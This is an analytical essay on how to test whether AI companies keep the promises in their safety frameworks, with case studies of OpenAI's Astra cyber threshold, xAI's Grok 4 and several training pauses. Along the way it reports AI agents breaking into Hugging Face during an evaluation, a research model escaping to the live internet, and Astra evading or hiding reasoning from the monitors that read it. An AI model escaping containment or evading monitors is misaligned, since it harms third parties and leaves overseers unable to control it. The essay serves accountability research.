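Besides keeping the set of companies fixed, the analyst should measure a law's effect only among the companies it covers, because including the others can make a successful law look like a failure. If a law raised the governance scores of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to 60% and the other seven companies' scores didn't change, the spread would fall from 14.5 points to zero among those five but grow from 12.1 to 20.9 points among all twelve.

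Signing the EU's Code is voluntary, so the companies that signed may be those whose frameworks already resembled it. SB 53 allows a cleaner test of a law's effect because companies above its size thresholds can't opt out.

Companies also change their texts before a law takes effect, so the "before" version should date from before they expected the law to pass. For SB 53, the versions in force in early 2025 would probably be suitable.

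Companies outside a law's reach may follow it anyway. Norway and Switzerland adjusted their environmental policies to EU law without being members, so comparing members with non-members would understate the EU's effect. A small developer that copied OpenAI's legal document would likewise make a law's effect look smaller.

Finally, a new danger can prompt companies to act at the same time. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model after the model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. If several companies tighten their cyber thresholds in 2026, Mythos may explain the change as well as any law does. An analyst could test this by comparing cyber clauses with biological ones, since a change caused by SB 53 should appear in both, while a reaction to Mythos should appear mostly in the cyber clauses.

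## Checking the texts against what companies did

Two companies may adopt the same clause, whether because of a law or a rival, and still behave differently when it applies. To find out whether they do, an analyst has to look for evidence of what each company did under each commitment.

### Four steps and four verdicts

1. Turn the commitment into an event that an outsider could observe, and write the event down before looking at the company's conduct.
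2. Find the version of the framework that was in force on the day the event should have happened.
3. Gather dated evidence, and note whether it comes from the company, from an outsider with access or from the public record.
4. Record the commitment as kept, broken, untested or unverifiable.

Suppose an invented Firm F promises to run a biology test on every new model and hold back any model that fails until its filters improve.

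| Verdict | What an outsider would find |
|---|---|
| Kept | A model fails in March. Firm F releases it in May, after better filters pass a second test |
| Broken | A model fails in March, and Firm F releases it that month unchanged |
| Untested | Every model so far has passed |
| Unverifiable | Firm F releases a model and publishes no test result |

The first step, turning each promise into an event that can be checked, is the hardest. This is easy for some promises. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months and published one in February 2026 and another in August, so anyone can check whether it kept to the schedule. OpenAI promises that safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a dangerous model, and the only corresponding event is OpenAI's own finding that they do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues,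 found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them.

Writing the event down first matters because most clauses can be read more than one way, and someone who already knows what the company did will be tempted to choose the reading that supports the verdict they expected.

Saving company documents on the day they appear helps with the third step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model card for its newest flagship, came out on 3 September, and its change log has entries for 9, 22 and 29 September. One edit expanded on the limits of the alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. An analyst who first opened the card in October would credit OpenAI with fuller caveats than it published on release day.

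### Promises that never came into play

Most of the demanding commitments in safety frameworks are conditional. If the condition has never been met, the company has neither kept nor broken the commitment, so the absence of violations is not evidence that the company intends to keep it.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about its commitment to halt when a model crosses a threshold. Suppose also that a sincere company would halt nine times out of ten, and an insincere one three times out of ten, because a delay sometimes suits it. If a model crosses and the company halts, the probability that it is sincere rises from 50% to 75%. If the company carries on, the probability falls to 12.5%. If no model crosses, both kinds of company behave the same way, and the probability stays at 50% however many years go by.

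For most of the twelve companies, the halt commitment has probably never applied, so it would be wrong to credit them with keeping it or to hold it against them.

The company usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, so one that wanted to avoid a halt could run easy tests and never find a dangerous model, and its promise would look untested. Calling a promise "untested" is therefore fair only if somebody outside the company has reason to think the threshold is still some way off. "Unverifiable" is the better label for Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in the summer of 2026, since METR later thought the company's July models might already have passed the early warning level.

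### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best test case so far, because OpenAI publicly acknowledged that it might have met one of its own halting conditions and then published a good deal about what it did.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework classifies a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. For a model at that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

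On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It paused internal activities with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. But the framework uses the word "halt", and work that met the new controls could continue.

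Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. Some Astra training and evaluation already met the new requirements, but a "significant number" of workloads were still paused. OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, while continuing with smaller ones. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) both designated Astra as Critical and declared the safeguards good enough for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the release began two days later with a limited set of organisations, and that paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days.

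Did OpenAI follow its text? That depends mainly on when the instruction to halt took effect and on what "specified" means.

On a strict reading, the instruction applied from 7 August, since a company that can't rule out a danger should act as if the danger were real. Under that reading, OpenAI had to have a finished Critical standard that day or stop completely until it had one. It seems to have done neither. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. On 1 September OpenAI said it had held back the larger runs while it "established higher bars" for the training environment, which suggests it was still settling parts of the standard during August, when smaller runs were under way.

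On a lenient reading, the instruction took effect only with the formal designation on 1 September. The new requirements were in place by then, so no halt was required. The text also calls for OpenAI only to specify safeguards, not to put them into operation, and the list of controls published on 7 August might count as a specification.

None of the three posts between the warning and the release gives a date on which OpenAI considered its Critical standard complete, so an outsider can't settle the matter. The table applies the four verdicts to this clause and to others that Astra triggered.

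| What version 2 provides | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross | OpenAI announced new controls 25 days before the designation | Kept |
| Halt further development until safeguards for the Critical level are specified | Partial pauses, while compliant work continued | Unverifiable |
| Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release | OpenAI judged that they did | Unverifiable |
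| Publish test results and the reasons for releasing | System card on the day of release | Kept, at least on timing |
| "We expect" to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August, but its post of 1 September still linked to the April 2025 version | Not met, though an expectation isn't a promise |

The last row is perhaps the most telling. OpenAI planned to have better rules by the time it needed them, but it had the model before the rules were ready.

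The evidence behind the third row is substantial, and nearly all of it is OpenAI's own. In tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built traps modelled on the July break-in at Hugging Face, which its agents had carried out during a cyber evaluation. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor. It was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and it sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors. Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the remaining risk was "sufficiently" small.

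### Grok 4 and the disappearing thresholds

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, so at launch outsiders had no company account of how the model had done on tests of dangerous abilities. As Stelling and colleagues noticed, its cyber results exceeded the thresholds in xAI's February draft, which the final text of August left out.

xAI released Grok 4 in July, when its safety framework was still a draft, so it had no final framework to judge the model by. Recording a broken commitment would miss this, since a company can fairly claim that a draft doesn't bind it. An analyst who used the August text instead would also miss it, finding nothing wrong because that text sets no threshold for Grok 4 to exceed.

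The Seoul commitments fit the case better, because they were in force and xAI had signed them. They called for companies to publish a framework by the French summit of February 2025 and to set out explicit processes to follow if they couldn't keep risks below their thresholds. xAI's draft arguably met the first commitment late or not at all. Without a model card, nobody outside the company could tell whether xAI had followed any process in July.

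xAI may have had an innocent reason for removing the thresholds. A benchmark score can be a poor sign of danger, and a company may learn this only when a harmless model exceeds the threshold. In that case, one would expect xAI to replace the cyber threshold with something better. The numerical limits that METR quotes from the final version concern refusals and honesty, so they are not a replacement. The order of events is consistent with a company rewriting its rules to fit its product, but it doesn't prove that motive.

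### Pauses that no clause required

In other cases, companies did more than their texts demanded.

On 20 September 2026, during training, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI contained the incident, then paused training and internal use of its most capable models until 1 October. During the 11-day pause, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, moved between systems and reached the internet.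 OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming.

When a safeguard fails, version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI only to check the information it has received and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. No clause required OpenAI to stop work on all its most capable models, though a strict reader could argue that a Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development too, and that an escape is good evidence they were missing.

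OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The framework did apply here, because it forbids releasing a model at the High level or above without sufficient safeguards and treats a misaligned model as one of the two main ways harm can happen.

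Anthropic's case is odder because it paused some training even though in February it had removed its unilateral promise to pause. In mid-August it published a 186-page risk report and took the position that no pause on its most capable models would be necessary if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its policy didn't require this, because its commitments to delay depend on a research threshold that it didn't announce it had met until November.

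A company with a halting clause and a company that had dropped one both stopped part of their training in the same summer. Anyone predicting their conduct from the two texts would have expected a larger difference.

### Was it the framework or the incidents?

A pause is good evidence that a framework works only if the framework caused the pause. In August, OpenAI said it paused because of the Hugging Face break-in and because Astra might be Critical. Sorting the pauses by date and scope partly separates these two reasons.

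| What OpenAI held back | When | Reason it gave | What version 2 required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | Immediately after the break-in | The break-in | No pause |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, exact dates not given | The break-in | No pause below the Critical level |
| Astra work that missed the new controls | From 7 August | Possible Critical capability | A halt until it specified a Critical standard |
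| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Both | Depends on when the halt took effect |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model's escape to the internet | A review of safeguards |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | More time to meet safety standards | No release without sufficient safeguards |

OpenAI says the two-week pause came after the July break-in, so it may have ended before 7 August, when OpenAI first warned about Astra. If it did, it can't have been a response to the Critical threshold, so it wouldn't be evidence that OpenAI obeyed its halting clause.

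The break-in and the September escape explain the first two rows and the fifth. The framework best explains the third, since OpenAI applied those restrictions specifically to Astra, which had no part in the break-in. The framework also gave OpenAI a threshold to compare its test results with and a reason to tell the public about them within a day. Without it, OpenAI might not have disclosed a strong result on an internal cyber test.

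Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed the new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed to an older promise to act if capabilities outran safety work. Both accounts may be true, but a company has an obvious interest in presenting a pause as foresight.

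One comparison suggests that incidents, rather than the frameworks, lead companies to pause. In June 2025, when OpenAI's models were approaching the High level for biology, there had been no comparable break-in. The company strengthened its safeguards and expanded its testing, and its later account mentions no pause. The comparison is weak because the framework doesn't call for a halt at High. Better evidence would come from a company that reached a threshold requiring a halt and stopped without a recent incident.

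Anthropic's August pauses also followed incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. No clause required the pauses, so the incidents and the public scrutiny that followed are the most natural explanation. The pauses were still real, but Anthropic might not pause again for a danger that nobody has yet seen.

By November, OpenAI's described practice had moved well beyond the 2025 text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release, and frontier training without live internet access. It also introduces safety cases. These would be strong commitments in a framework, but the company post presents them as current practice. One is also hedged, since the Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the Preparedness Framework, "may" review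 the decisions.

### What studies of follow-through have measured

Case studies show how single clauses worked, but not how often companies follow through. The largest systematic attempt to measure this covers an earlier set of promises, the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards. Researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, scored each company on every indicator using public evidence up to late 2024, and gave the evidence behind the 480 scores.

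OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. At least one company scored 100% on six of the eight commitments, and at least one scored zero on five. So on at least three commitments, one company did everything the researchers looked for and another did nothing they could find. Earlier signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher, and the two groups overlap heavily.

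The correlation has at least two explanations. Joining an industry body may make a company more careful, or the companies that signed first may already have been doing what they agreed to do. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it measures conduct only once, with no record from before the promises. It also scores what companies disclosed. Apple publishes little about its internal work, so some of its missing marks could reflect silence rather than neglect. Firm F's missing test result raises the same problem, and a fifth score for "no evidence either way" would have helped.

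Some findings that seem to show whether companies kept their commitments measure something else. Despite its title, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Future of Life Institute's announcement of its winter index, compares companies with an outside benchmark. It reports that practices at eight companies fell far short of "emerging global standards". A company can keep every promise it made and still fall short of a standard it never accepted. Similarly, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index's scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

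There is even less evidence on whether companies comply with California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, published a year after the law passed, still listed a stronger system for evaluating companies among California's needs.

Ambiguous wording in OpenAI's framework would make a breach hard to prove. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber capability in February 2026. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of such models, but the explanation beside that rule ties the danger to a combination of cyber capability and the ability to work alone on long tasks. The rule could therefore cover every High cyber model that OpenAI uses widely inside the company, or only those that can also work alone for long periods. A regulator would have to choose a reading and decide how many employees make a deployment large before it could find a violation.

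The second is scope. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models the company has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal use where a model might get around oversight. The instruction to halt development is in the other document. Astra was unreleased in August 2026, so a breach of OpenAI's best-known promise might fall mostly outside the document OpenAI gives the state to describe how it complies.

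### Evidence that companies control

Nearly every date in the Astra case comes from OpenAI. No outsider could have known on 7 August that the company had paused anything. Brundage et al. (2026) concluded that outsiders cannot reliably check the leading companies' claims about safety and security, and proposed graded levels of assurance for audits.

The available outside evidence suggests caution about companies' self-reports but doesn't show them to be false. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. A cautious analyst would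 record the repair as "kept, on the company's account".

Surveys are also limited because companies answer the questions themselves. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for companies has 16 questions on whistleblowing policies and only 3 on internal deployment, where conduct is hardest to see from outside.

Sometimes outsiders learn about an internal practice only because it failed. In August OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and large training runs, and hadn't covered all the other work in which models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that, as a result, nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new system, which raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before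 the agents got into Hugging Face. An analyst working in June could not have known about the gap and would have had no reason to doubt the company's oversight.

Even the existence of a team can be in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the group that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports OpenAI's reply that the team still exists. If the team had gone, much of the framework's procedure would have lost the people who carried it out, with no change to the text. The right entry for such a dispute is "unverifiable", with both accounts and their dates.

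### Keeping the rule and missing the danger

The Hugging Face break-in also illustrates the gap between following a framework's rules and preventing harm. OpenAI's rules for models at the High level focus on release and large-scale internal deployment. The break-in happened during an evaluation, which is not clearly either. As far as the published text shows, OpenAI could have complied with its whole framework on the day its agents attacked another company, so a compliance check could accurately record its commitments as kept.

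OpenAI requires monitoring of all tool use by its Astra model, inside and outside the company, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. An auditor could confirm that the monitors were running. But the monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's tests found Astra less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. OpenAI could therefore keep following the same rule while the rule protects less with each new model. To catch this, an analyst needs to record whether each measure still works, beside the verdict on compliance, and test the measure again with every new model.
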